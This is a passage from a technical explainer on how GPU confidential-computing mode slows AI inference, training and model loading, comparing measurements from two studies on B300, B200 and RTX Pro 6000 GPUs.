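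The two studies disagree about the fixed overhead. Yin and Wang infer about 330 microseconds per copy, while Asad and Grunseid put the encryption set-up for a small transfer at 3 to 6 microseconds. They probably timed different operations, and neither team could observe the process inside the driver and GPU. Both agree that the remedy is to make fewer transfers and let other work continue during each one.

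Faster GPUs make the problem more visible. If a step takes *c* milliseconds of calculation and confidential mode adds *o*, the share of speed lost is

*o* / (*c* + *o*)

With *o* = 2, a GPU that calculates for 18 ms loses 10%, while one that does the same work in 6 ms loses 25%. Yin and Wang measured a similar difference between two real GPUs, with the same kind of workload losing about 10% on an RTX Pro 6000 and about 26% on the much faster B300.

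Servers often store the intermediate results of a conversation in main memory to free space on the GPU, then copy them back when the user returns. This is slow because it moves a lot of data while the user waits. Keeping the results on the GPU avoids most of the delay. It should also give other customers on the machine less to observe, since Song's timing channel depends on sustained writes to main memory.

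Loading a model moves even more data, but software causes much of the delay. GPT-OSS-120B took 287 seconds to load on the B300 with vLLM's standard method and 8.4 seconds with Yin and Wang's. Both measurements were in confidential mode, so the 34-fold slowdown they report compares two loading programs. Copying the model's 59 GiB of files would take under six seconds even at 11 GB per second.

Encrypting NVLink traffic slows communication between GPUs, and better software can reduce the slowdown but not remove it. In Asad and Grunseid's tests with four B200s, the throughput of an operation that combines results from all the GPUs fell 16%, from 185 to 156 GB per second. The median delay for a very small message rose from 3.7 to 14.5 microseconds. Training slows down more than generating long answers does, because in training the GPUs combine large amounts of data at every step.

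The slowdown follows a similar pattern when a model answers prompts. The GPUs exchange much more data while processing the prompt than while generating each token. With MiniMax-M2.7 on eight GPUs, confidential mode slowed 256-token answers by 14%, and 2,048-token answers by between 1% and 5% across several runs. Running the model on four GPUs instead of eight halved the loss and kept 94% of the speed, so customers may do better with fewer GPUs.

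Work spread over several servers is likely to slow down more. Network cards can normally exchange data directly with a GPU's memory, but confidential mode blocks this, so the data must pass through the CPU and the staging buffer at both ends. Neither study measured the resulting slowdown. A newer standard called TDISP would let the GPU and network card exchange data with a confidential VM directly, but it was not yet available on the systems either team used.
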